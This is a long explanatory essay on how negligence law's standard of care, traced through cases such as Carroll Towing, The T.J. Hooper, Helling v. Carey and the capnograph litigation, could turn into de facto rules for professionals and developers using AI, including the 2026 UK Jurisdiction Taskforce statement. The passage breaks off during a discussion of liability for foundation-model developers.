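# How negligence standards of care could become de facto AI safety rules

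## How negligence law decides what counts as reasonable care

Negligence is the legal fault of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. It is the usual ground for suing a careless driver, or a surgeon who left a swab inside a patient. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges developed this law case by case, and legislatures have mostly kept its central test, which is whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken.

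That test also applies to new tools. Doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read scans and lawyers use it to draft documents, but few statutes specify when they should use it or how closely they should check it. When someone is harmed, a court has to answer those questions afterwards, and its answer may change what people outside the case do. A *de facto rule* is a requirement that no statute or regulator imposes but that people follow because they would probably be liable if they didn't. Some lawyers expect negligence cases to produce workable de facto rules for AI. Others expect the cases to distort good practice, or would leave the rules to legislators. Much of that disagreement depends on how negligence claims work in general.

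### What the injured person must prove

Suppose a delivery driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The cyclist must show that each is more likely than not.

Duty is rarely in dispute, since courts now recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks for other people. Breach is conduct that falls below the *standard of care*, the level of care a court measures the defendant's conduct against. Running the light is clearly a breach. To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the leg would not have broken but for the driver's conduct, and that the link between the two is not too remote. For example, if the injured cyclist misses a flight, takes a later one and dies when it crashes, the driver is not liable for the death. Finally, the cyclist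 must have suffered actual damage. A driver who runs the same light on an empty street may be fined, but nobody has a negligence claim.

The damage requirement also limits which losses count. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases, and courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Choi notes that professional malpractice is an exception, so a client can sue a lawyer whose mistake caused only financial loss.

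Most of the argument in hard cases is about breach. The standard is objective, so it doesn't depend on the defendant's own judgment or skill. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) retells the old example of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. A farmer's neighbours repeatedly warned him that his hayrick might catch fire. He sincerely thought it was safe, but it burned, and he had to pay for the buildings that burned with it. Choi points out that a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver likewise owe the same care on a public road.

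### Weighing a precaution

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. The barge broke loose after a tug's crew had adjusted its moorings, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it below the waterline. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had been ashore for twenty-one hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away.

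Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the *Hand formula*, reasonable care requires a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

At a warehouse with an open loading dock, for example, there might be a 1% chance each year that a visiting driver falls off the edge, and a fall might cost $300,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × $300,000, or $3,000 a year. Leaving off a guard rail is a breach if the rail would cost $2,000 a year, but not if it would cost $5,000, even though someone may well fall one day.

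Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the $2,000 rail would only cut the chance of a fall from 1% to 0.4%. It would then prevent 0.006 × $300,000, or $1,800, in expected harm a year. That is less than the rail costs, so leaving it out would no longer be negligent under this test. For a new technology, often nobody knows how much harm a precaution would prevent.

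Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Hand put no figures on his variables; he reasoned from the crowded harbour, the short January days and the wartime activity. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, describes the English version as a framework for judgment, not a formula. English judges also weigh how socially useful the defendant's activity was.

### Custom, and the professions that set their own standard

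In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant can point to *custom*, meaning what people in a trade or profession ordinarily do, as evidence of reasonable care, but custom does not settle the matter. Hand made this point in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without radios, when he wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices.

Under a *professional standard*, courts have traditionally judged doctors largely by what competent members of their profession do, which expert witnesses usually have to prove. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, finds two reasons for this privilege. Judges doubted that lay jurors could sensibly condemn a method most physicians use, and they trusted physicians more than railways or carmakers to put safety ahead of profit. Choi adds that where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority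 school can still count as due care.

Peters thinks the privilege is a bad idea because it protects obsolete methods and exposes doctors who adopt new ones early to liability. If an innovator's patient is harmed, the innovator cannot cite common practice as a defense. University physicians told Peters that following common practice was safer, even when it relied on discredited methods. Common practice can also be slow to change. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

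Under the *Bolam test* in English law, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers, even a minority, would accept the practice. The test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either, and the hospital won.

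Taken alone, this test would let a profession excuse almost any practice that enough of its members followed. The House of Lords qualified it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a dispute over whether a competent doctor would have put a breathing tube into a two-year-old in respiratory distress. The court held that expert support counts only if it has logical and defensible grounds, which means the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It found the case against inserting the tube defensible, so the claim failed.

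How much the qualification limits courts' deference to professional opinion is debatable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated it as a power to reject such opinion "in a rare case". A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient who later died. The court found no breach, because a responsible body of doctors shared the cardiologist's view that the drugs were not a reasonable option for someone without pain or a clear diagnosis. But Berz notes that judges have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology, where even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient.

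Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), judges, rather than the medical profession, have decided which risks of a recommended treatment a patient should be told about, because the choice to run those risks belongs to the patient. *Bolam* therefore does not govern that part of a doctor's work.

### The 2024 American restatement

American law has been moving away from custom. Peters counted twelve states that had expressly rejected custom as the measure of reasonable care by 2000 and nine more that had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, together about 40% of the states. In others, appellate courts still referred to custom in their opinions, but trial judges let experts testify simply that the care was or was not acceptable.

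The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. In May 2024 its members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, according to its announcement *Torts* (2024). A restatement is an organised summary of judge-made law. Courts often cite restatements but do not have to follow them.

Section 5 sets the physician's standard as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the state of medical knowledge at the time and the resources available locally, according to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). So a rural clinic does not have to match a teaching hospital's equipment.

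The wording was a compromise. Peters, who advised the drafters, reports that an early version presumed custom to be correct and that the strongest objections came from the patients' side. The drafters dropped the presumption. They also declined to put "reasonable physician" in the definition because, in Peters's view, they feared that jurors would invent their own medical norms. Peters regards the adopted wording and "reasonable physician" as equivalent in practice, and some summaries treat them that way. For example, UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*, an online supplement to a health law casebook, attributes a "reasonable physician" concept to Section 5.

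The standard still depends on medical opinion in either phrasing, but a doctor can now lose a case despite doing what most colleagues do, if those colleagues would themselves admit that the common practice is not good enough. This could matter a great deal for a new tool. Under a pure custom standard, a hospital without the tool is safe from liability for lacking it until most hospitals have it. Section 5 would let an expert testify before then that competent physicians no longer work without it.

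But the drafters did not want courts to set standards far above the profession's own. In their comments, they call *Helling v. Carey* (1974) anomalous. In that case, the Washington Supreme Court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the specialty did not routinely screen patients under 40, whose risk was about one in 25,000. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, predicts that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now instead of adopting the drafters' approach.

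### Judge, jury and expert

In the United States, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty and whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The jury normally decides whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable. In England, a judge now performs both roles in almost all negligence cases.

When the defendant is a professional, jurors usually rely on expert testimony to decide whether the care was reasonable. Under New Jersey's model instruction, as described by the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, jurors must take the proper medical standard from the expert testimony rather than guess at it. Section 6 of the restatement likewise requires a qualified expert, unless the breach is a matter of common knowledge, the provider admits it, or the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. When the experts disagree, jurors have to choose between them, and the evidence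 Peters collects suggests that they give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. Patients won only about half of the trials that independent physicians thought they should have won, and 10 to 20% of those the physicians rated as weak.

Sometimes a legislature has already settled what reasonable care requires. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the standard of care if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of accident that occurred. A cyclist hit by a driver who ran a red light, in breach of the traffic code, need not argue about what a prudent driver would have done, but must still prove causation and damage. Obeying the statute is not a complete defence, since a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

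### How one dispute becomes a de facto rule

If a driver falls at the loading dock, sues and wins, the verdict binds only the two parties. Jurors give no reasons, and another jury could decide the next case differently. Only an appeal court's ruling on a point of law sets a precedent, and such rulings can be very narrow. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand said the court was holding only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had some excuse. Still, any barge owner in New York harbour could have acted on that ruling immediately.

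Most claims never get that far, because the parties settle. A settlement sets no precedent and is often confidential, but it still makes carelessness more expensive. Peters cites studies in which both the chance of a malpractice settlement and its size rise with the strength of the patient's evidence. After paying for one fall, the warehouse's insurer can also ask every other warehouse it insures whether its docks have rails, and charge more or refuse cover if they don't, so that an owner who has never heard of the case buys a rail to renew a policy.

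Next, the trade association adds rails to its safety guide. By the next trial, most docks have rails, an expert cites the guide, and a defendant without rails has to argue against custom. Hurwitz and Lu describe much the same sequence for technologies in general, from scattered practice to written standards to terms in contracts and insurance policies. They warn that it can take decades, as it did with car safety. In their survey of reported technology cases, judges almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, so following a de facto rule lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit but doesn't remove it.

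Professional guidance can shorten the process. Berz reports that English judges increasingly rely on clinical guidelines, and a doctor who departs from one without explanation risks being found negligent. Under the American restatement, a doctor may cite a guideline as evidence of good care, but a patient may not use one to prove a violation. A guideline on a new tool would therefore put more pressure to comply on an English doctor than on an American one whose state follows the restatement.

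None of this guarantees that the resulting rule is good. Charles Foster, writing on the University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, complains that medical law is circular, because judges look to what responsible clinicians do while clinicians do what they think judges expect. A practice can therefore become standard without anyone having checked that it helps patients. Hurwitz and Lu recount that when X-rays were new, surgeons were advised to obtain them in difficult cases, even if chiefly for their own protection. This is *defensive practice*, which means ordering extra tests or taking extra steps to avoid being sued, not because the patient or client needs them.

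Berz's analysis of medical AI separates two ways to be at fault with a new tool. *Negligent non-use* is failing to use AI where reasonable care required it, as when a radiologist reads a scan unaided and misses a tumour that widely used software would have flagged. *Negligent use* is using AI without reasonable care, for example by not checking its output. The two claims require different proof. For non-use, the patient has to show that the software would probably have caught the tumour and that the radiologist would have acted on the warning in time. If the claim is careless use, the faulty output is already in the file, and the patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have noticed the fault.

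## What courts did when earlier technologies spread

Long before AI lawsuits, courts had to decide when a careful person would adopt a new device and how far that person could trust it. The best-known American case on when to adopt a device is *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Radios on tugboats

On March 7, 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for northern ports, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight the next day, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last shelter before New York. A gale caught them off Atlantic City ten to twelve hours later. The rear barge in each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on March 10.

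Four other tugs with similar tows had left the same afternoon and stopped at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the captains, and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose*, whose set was homemade, said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the reports.

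In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge held the tugs' owner partly responsible for the losses, largely because it had not followed the custom of equipping tugs with working radios. One of the owner's witnesses had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried them, and the judge called this almost a universal practice.

The owner appealed. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but gave different reasons. He found that owners had no general custom of supplying radios, since only one towing company did so and other captains had brought their own. In the case's best-known passage, he wrote that custom is never the final measure of care, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. A radio cost little and was fairly reliable if maintained. It gave warnings that a captain could get in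 no other way, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre. Since some people in the trade had thought radios necessary, Hand concluded that they were right and the others "too slack".

Hand's famous remark about lagging trades went further than the facts required. If the owners had no settled custom, the defendant had no custom to rely on, so the decision itself establishes only that divided practice is no defence.

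Legal scholar Richard Epstein's *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) attacked the factual basis of Hand's opinion in that case. According to Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), Epstein reviewed the record and concluded that Hand had misread the facts and taken precedents out of context to write "a populist manifesto". At least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios.

Epstein seems to be right about the state of the trade. The trial judge counted the tugs with radios aboard, whoever owned them, while Hand counted only the owners who supplied them. Only the first number matters for a barge's safety in a storm. Hand's count has some merit, since only the captains were responsible for maintaining the private sets, and the sets on these two tugs had failed. But on either count, the case is poor evidence that courts can push a backward industry forward, because most of the industry had already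 adopted radios.

The economically minded scholars William Landes and Richard Posner objected more generally that if a device costs much less than the harm it prevents, and the people it protects are paying customers, the industry would probably already be using it. As a federal judge, Posner later argued in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993) that courts should rarely second-guess custom when the potential victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere or demand a lower price. Strangers have no such bargaining power, so custom should be no defence when they are the potential victims.

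Hemel answers that an industry may not know what its safety devices are worth. Suppose a radio costs 7 and a tug without one faces expected losses of 10. The radio is equally likely to prevent 9 or 1 of that loss. The expected saving is 5, so nobody buys one. A study costing 2 would reveal which figure is right, but a single owner would gain only 1 from it on average, because half the time it would lead to buying a radio for 7 that saves 9. The study would pay for itself if its result applied to three or more tugs, but each owner would rather let another pay for it. After an accident, a lawsuit gives both sides a reason to gather the evidence, and a published judgment makes the answer available to everyone. This is a decent defence of letting courts look beyond custom, provided that they get the answer right and that cases reach judgment. Most cases settle, and Hemel accepts that the argument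 favours policies that would make settlement less common.

### A glaucoma test for younger patients

Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 because she was short-sighted, and they fitted her with contact lenses. Over the next nine years she returned repeatedly with problems that the doctors blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Thomas Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

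In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent as a matter of law for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma. Expert witnesses on both sides had agreed that the profession did not require routine tests at that age. Carey, one of the doctors, put the incidence of glaucoma at about one in 25,000 or less among people under 40, against 2 to 3% among people over 40. The jury had found for the doctors, but the court overturned the verdict, quoting Hand's point that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. It left a new jury to decide only the damages.

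The court stressed that the test was simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive", and that it could catch the disease before the damage became irreversible. The opinion contains no dollar figures. At one case in 25,000, a $5 test, for example, would cost $125,000 per case found. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the court did not make the comparison. It reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Taken literally, that reasoning would require doctors to give almost any cheap test to almost anyone, however rare the disease.

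The sum also leaves out false alarms. The majority wrote that the test involved no judgment, but Justice Robert Utter, in a concurrence for three of the nine justices, pointed out that a high reading calls for further tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. He also thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. In his view, the court was really imposing something close to *strict liability* (liability for harm without proof of carelessness), because the doctors could have prevented the loss and the patient should not have to bear it.

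The Washington legislature responded in 1975 with a statute, RCW 4.24.290, that required a patient to prove that the doctor had failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. The statute may have been meant to restore custom as a defence, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the state's supreme court held that the rule in *Helling* had survived. The original bill had referred to the care that other doctors "practiced", and the court gave weight to the change of wording because doctors may possess the skill to give a test that they don't usually give.

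A second statute, from 1976, holds doctors to the standard of a "reasonably prudent" provider. LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*, a summary of a 1983 decision, reports that the court read the statute as adopting *Helling* because the legislature had chosen that wording over the older phrase "average practitioner". So *Helling* remained good law in Washington after two rounds of legislation.

### Carbon dioxide monitors in operating rooms

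On November 7, 1987, LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old, had elective surgery under general anaesthesia at the Washington Hospital Center in Washington, D.C. Her family alleged that the nurse-anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe. The supervising anaesthesiologist watched her chest and listened for breath sounds, which was the usual way to check the tube's placement. A few minutes later the surgeon noticed that her blood was dark. Her heart stopped. The team revived her, but lack of oxygen had caused permanent brain damage.

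A capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, would have given an early warning that the tube was in the oesophagus, because almost no carbon dioxide comes back through a tube placed there. The hospital had not supplied one. The nurse and the anaesthesiologist settled during the trial, leaving the hospital as the only defendant. The jury awarded Thompson $4.586 million.

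In *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990), the hospital argued on appeal that nobody had proved that the standard of care required a capnograph in 1987. The D.C. Court of Appeals held that a reasonable juror could find that a reasonably prudent hospital of the same type, judged by national standards, would have supplied one. The ruling was more modest than the one in *Helling*, because the judges did not themselves declare that hospitals needed the device.

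The evidence listed in Casebriefsco's summary of *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* was fairly thin. The family's expert, Stephen Steen, testified that his own hospital and many others had capnographs by 1985, but he gave no figure. He also referred to two publications. In one, the anaesthesiologists' national society "encouraged" the use of capnographs. The other, from Harvard's teaching hospitals, called monitoring carbon dioxide "an emerging standard". Neither made the device mandatory for hospitals in general. The defence's expert conceded that his hospital in Iowa had installed capnographs in every operating room by early 1986, and that many other hospitals were converting by 1987.

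The most damaging document was a requisition form from the hospital's own head of anaesthesiology. He had asked for capnographs around the end of 1986, warning on the form that without them the hospital would "fail to meet the national standard of care". At trial he testified that no such standard had existed in November 1987, but the jury was free to believe what he had written instead. Cass (1991), in *From the Literature*, a commentary in an anaesthesia safety newsletter, adds that the form called for the monitors to be working by July 1987, four months before Thompson's operation. An institution that asks its specialists what equipment they need and then does not buy it may therefore be creating evidence against itself.

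Capnographs first spread for reasons other than the verdict. Cass describes a Massachusetts insurer that offered anaesthesiologists a discount from July 1987 if they used both capnographs and oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Within six months, 97% of those it insured had installed both. The appeal court ruled about three years after the offer began.

### Software that reviews documents

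Lawyers' own work has changed in a similar way. Each side in a lawsuit normally has to search its files and hand over the relevant documents, which may mean sorting through millions of emails. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to rank or sort the rest.

Some lawyers hesitated to use predictive coding, software that identifies relevant documents in a lawsuit, before a judge had approved it. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck of the federal trial court in Manhattan approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. The parties had accepted the method in principle but disagreed about the details. Peck reasoned that there were too many emails for people to read them all, and that research had shown the software to be at least as good as manual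 review. He did not say that lawyers had to use it. The English High Court followed in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where the parties agreed on the method and had more than three million documents left after duplicates were removed. The judge found no evidence that the software would be less accurate than people, and expected it to cost far less.

Courts were more willing to allow document-review software than to require it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), an employee suing the city wanted it to use the software instead of keyword searches. Judge Peck thought the software was generally the better tool but refused to order its use, because the party producing the documents is usually best placed to choose its own method. He wrote that refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

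England went further by changing its court rules. Since a pilot scheme began in 2019, parties in many of the High Court's business cases have had to consider technology-assisted review. If they decide against it, they should explain why, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review. This expectation came from rule-makers, not from a lawsuit over a botched search. None of these decisions held a lawyer liable to a client for reviewing documents by hand, so they are only indirect evidence of how a negligence court would treat a firm that avoids new software.

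### Trusting the instrument too much

The disputes described above involve people who went without a tool, or wanted to. *Brouse v. United States* (1949) is an early case about relying on a tool too much. An Army plane flying on autopilot collided with another aircraft, and a federal court in Ohio held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a constant lookout. Using an autopilot was lawful and not careless in itself. But autopilots of that era could hold a course and could not see other planes, so a careful pilot had to keep doing the part of the job that the autopilot could not do.

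*Gates v. Jensen*, the case on the first Washington statute, raised a subtler problem than *Helling*, in which the doctors had not measured the patient's eye pressure. Elisabeth Gates complained that her doctor had measured hers but relied too much on the result. She was 54 and had reported blurring and gaps in her vision, and her severe short-sightedness doubled her risk of glaucoma. The reading was borderline, but her doctor told her that all was well without dilating her pupils or testing her field of vision, although both steps were inexpensive and safe. She later lost much of her sight. The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury could consider whether reasonable prudence required more than the profession usually did.

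A court that blames a missing device can also distract from how people use the devices they have. In *Apnea Issue More Important Than Monitors*, a letter responding to Cass, Hamilton (1992) argued that the real error in Thompson's case was to stop a healthy patient from breathing on her own during minor surgery. Hamilton, an anaesthesiologist in San Francisco who had supported the development of capnographs, complained that official monitoring standards made it easy to blame "something and someone else", and predicted that the award would scare hospitals into buying monitors. The letter offers no data, and a monitor would still have helped once the tube was in the wrong place. But the worry is reasonable, since it is much easier to prove that a hospital had no monitor than that its anaesthesiologists exercised poor judgment.

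### What moved the courts

In the cases about a missing device, no court required anyone to adopt an untried one. In each case, the device was already on the market and someone in a similar position was using it. Even in *Helling*, where the doctors had fully followed professional custom, eye doctors routinely gave the same test to patients over 40.

The courts in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* relied mainly on the devices' low cost and known benefit, though neither court measured these carefully. It probably helped that each device supplied a single fact with an obvious use: a storm was coming, or the pressure in an eye was too high. It is harder to establish the benefit of a tool that offers an opinion its user must weigh against their own.

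Early adopters and written guidance mattered more in the capnograph case, and fairly soft guidance was enough. In a similar New York case, *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was injured when the plain glass door of his bath enclosure shattered. According to the extract in Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, the tenant showed that shatterproof materials had been in common use since at least the early 1950s, and that safety organisations and federal publications had warned against plain glass in such places. The state's highest court held that this evidence could support a finding of negligence, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a statute that did not cover existing doors. So equipment that was acceptable when installed can fall below the standard of care as practice changes.

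The trial judge in the tugboat case relied on testimony of 90% adoption. The expert against the hospital could name only four comparable hospitals with capnographs besides his own, according to Cass. In *Farrell Lines, Incorporated v. Birkenstein* (1962), a federal court in New York found "no general practice" of supplying harbour tugs with radar, although about 71% of one large company's tugs there had it. These cases set no clear threshold for how many early adopters are enough, and a defendant could not have worked out in advance whether adoption was wide enough to count against it.

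Cases such as *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* also make courts seem more willing to reject custom than they are. Law students read them because they are striking, and cases in which defendants escaped liability for lacking a new device are less memorable. Hemel reports Landes and Posner's finding that later courts citing *The T.J. Hooper* have generally not followed Hand in rejecting the custom defence outright.

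The two cases conflict most sharply over expert opinion. The jury in Thompson's case could find against the hospital because there was expert evidence that careful hospitals were already supplying capnographs, and a malpractice plaintiff in the District of Columbia usually needs such evidence. In *Helling* the experts agreed unanimously that the profession did not require the test, and the doctors still lost. Under the approach in Thompson's case, a hospital that has not bought software that flags tumours becomes vulnerable to a negligence claim once a credible expert is willing to testify that careful hospitals use it. Under *Helling*, the hospital could be vulnerable even earlier, if a court decided that the software was cheap, harmless and effective. Courts in most states are more likely to follow the approach in Thompson's case, since few have been willing to overrule a unanimous profession.

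## The view that existing negligence law can supply the rules

Judges decided negligence cases about radios on tugs and carbon dioxide monitors in operating rooms without a statute on either device, and many lawyers expect them to do the same with AI. They argue that the duty to take reasonable care is general enough to cover tools nobody imagined when judges developed it, and that courts can work out what it requires by comparing each new dispute with older ones. If so, legislators don't need to write separate liability rules for AI.

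### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest English version of this view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology, published it as a legal statement on July 7, 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. Six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with eight outside experts, and the taskforce invited public comments on a draft in January and February 2026.

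The statement does not bind any court. Its drafters warn that it is not legal advice and that nobody should apply it directly to their own case, according to *FutureProof* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Still, the taskforce reports that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Later legislation also reflected its conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Judges may find less to adopt this time because whether a solicitor took reasonable care depends on the facts of each case, whereas whether a cryptoasset counts as property is a question of law that a judge can answer once for everyone.

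The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". *AI liability*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the difficulties that the drafters trace to this autonomy: the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over the results. The drafters think these difficulties are no greater than the ones courts have overcome with earlier technologies. Matthew Lavy, who chaired the drafting committee, concluded that remedies for AI harms do not require "a new liability regime". The European Union has no such regime either, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes.

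The statement covers only unintended harm. Where the parties have a contract, the drafters expect it to settle who pays. Negligence is the main route to compensation for everyone else, such as a patient who has never dealt with the company that supplies the hospital's software.

In the drafters' analysis, the duty of care becomes less certain further up the supply chain. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty with or without AI. The company that built the scan-reading application may also owe the patient a duty, if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying *foundation model*, a general-purpose system on which other companies build products, is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman warns that this leaves application developers in a "squeezed middle",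 because they may be liable to people further down the chain but unable to recover the money from the model developer.

Hospitals would find it harder to avoid liability. An NHS trust owes its patients a *non-delegable duty*, which means it remains responsible for their care even when it uses a contractor. The drafters conclude that a trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if the trust itself took every reasonable step. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. According to Mills & Reeve, this part was not in the January draft. It matters a good deal to patients because they would not have to work out which software company was at fault before suing.

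The drafters think an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has been sending out updates to fix safety risks, which could discourage developers from sending them. A&O Shearman replies that a developer who stops sending updates would also increase the chance of harm, and might be in breach if a court found a duty anyway. That is probably enough to keep most developers updating their products, but the distinction still seems to penalise the more responsible companies.

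### What the taskforce expects of professionals

The statement is most specific about professionals. It starts from the *Bolam* test, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test still applies to clinicians who use AI.

The drafters conclude from this test that professionals should carry out due diligence on a system before using it on client work, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested provider. Professionals should also make sure the system has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain to the client, at least in broad terms, how it works. A solicitor who puts a client's confidential information into an insecure system is "highly likely" to be in breach. A professional who doesn't oversee the output is probably in breach too, and oversight may mean looking for biases as well as errors.

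Telling the client about the AI is also part of the job, but it doesn't excuse careless work. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the drafters' example of a lawyer who uses AI to estimate a claim's chances of success without telling the client, and so has probably breached the duty of care. If the lawyer tells the client but relies on a poor estimate, the client can still sue over it.

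Some of these expectations could work as safety rules immediately. For example, a law firm can ban insecure systems and check whether its staff comply. "Sufficient testing" and "oversight" are much vaguer. They don't specify what error rate a radiologist can accept, or whether the radiologist should re-read every scan the software has cleared or only a sample. The drafters leave such details to professional guidance and expert witnesses, so the answer depends on what each profession has already worked out.

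The drafters also accept that a professional can be liable for negligent non-use. The test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used AI in that context, and they regard this as the same question that arises for any other tool. They give three examples, which Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out:

- A solicitor fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.
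- An auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not practically review each one.
- A radiologist fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.

The example of the solicitor is the most convincing. It concerns the Business and Property Courts, where the rules already require many parties to consider document-review software. The duty is also modest, because the solicitor only has to raise the possibility. But rule-makers had already largely created the rule, so the example provides little evidence about whether negligence law could have produced it by itself.

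In the radiologist example, the drafters assume facts that the parties would dispute. If everyone agreed that a tool was extremely effective and affordable, few people would defend not using it, and the Hand formula would also treat that as negligent. In a real lawsuit, experts would disagree about how many extra tumours the tool finds and how many false alarms it causes. The radiologist may also have had no say in what the hospital bought.

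The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers called the radiologist example "overly simplistic" in its consultation response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), even though its members represent injured people, who might have benefited from a new way to sue. It argued that failure to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent. In its view, a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges have recommended it. The final statement kept the example.

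The association's conditions are much stricter than those in the American capnograph case, where a few early adopters and some soft guidance were enough. They are probably closer to what an English judge would require, since under *Bolam* a doctor who worked without the tool need only show that one responsible body of peers would have done the same. An English duty to use AI would therefore tend to arise after medical opinion had come to favour using it.

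Professionals may change their behaviour before any court issues a judgment. Browne Jacobson already advises professional indemnity insurers to reconsider how their policies treat clients' use of AI. If insurers start asking about due diligence and oversight on renewal forms, the taskforce's list could become a de facto rule.

### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI developers

Developers of general-purpose models have fairly little to worry about on the taskforce's view. Ketan Ramakrishnan, an American law professor, thinks negligence can do more. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main source of liability for companies that build foundation models. Most of the scholarship on AI liability favours other regimes.

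One alternative to negligence is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose releasing a model would create $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would collect $20 million in fees, and would also cause $40 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million on the release, so it would withhold the model even though releasing it would leave society $60 million better off. In a negligence case, the court can count all the benefits when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

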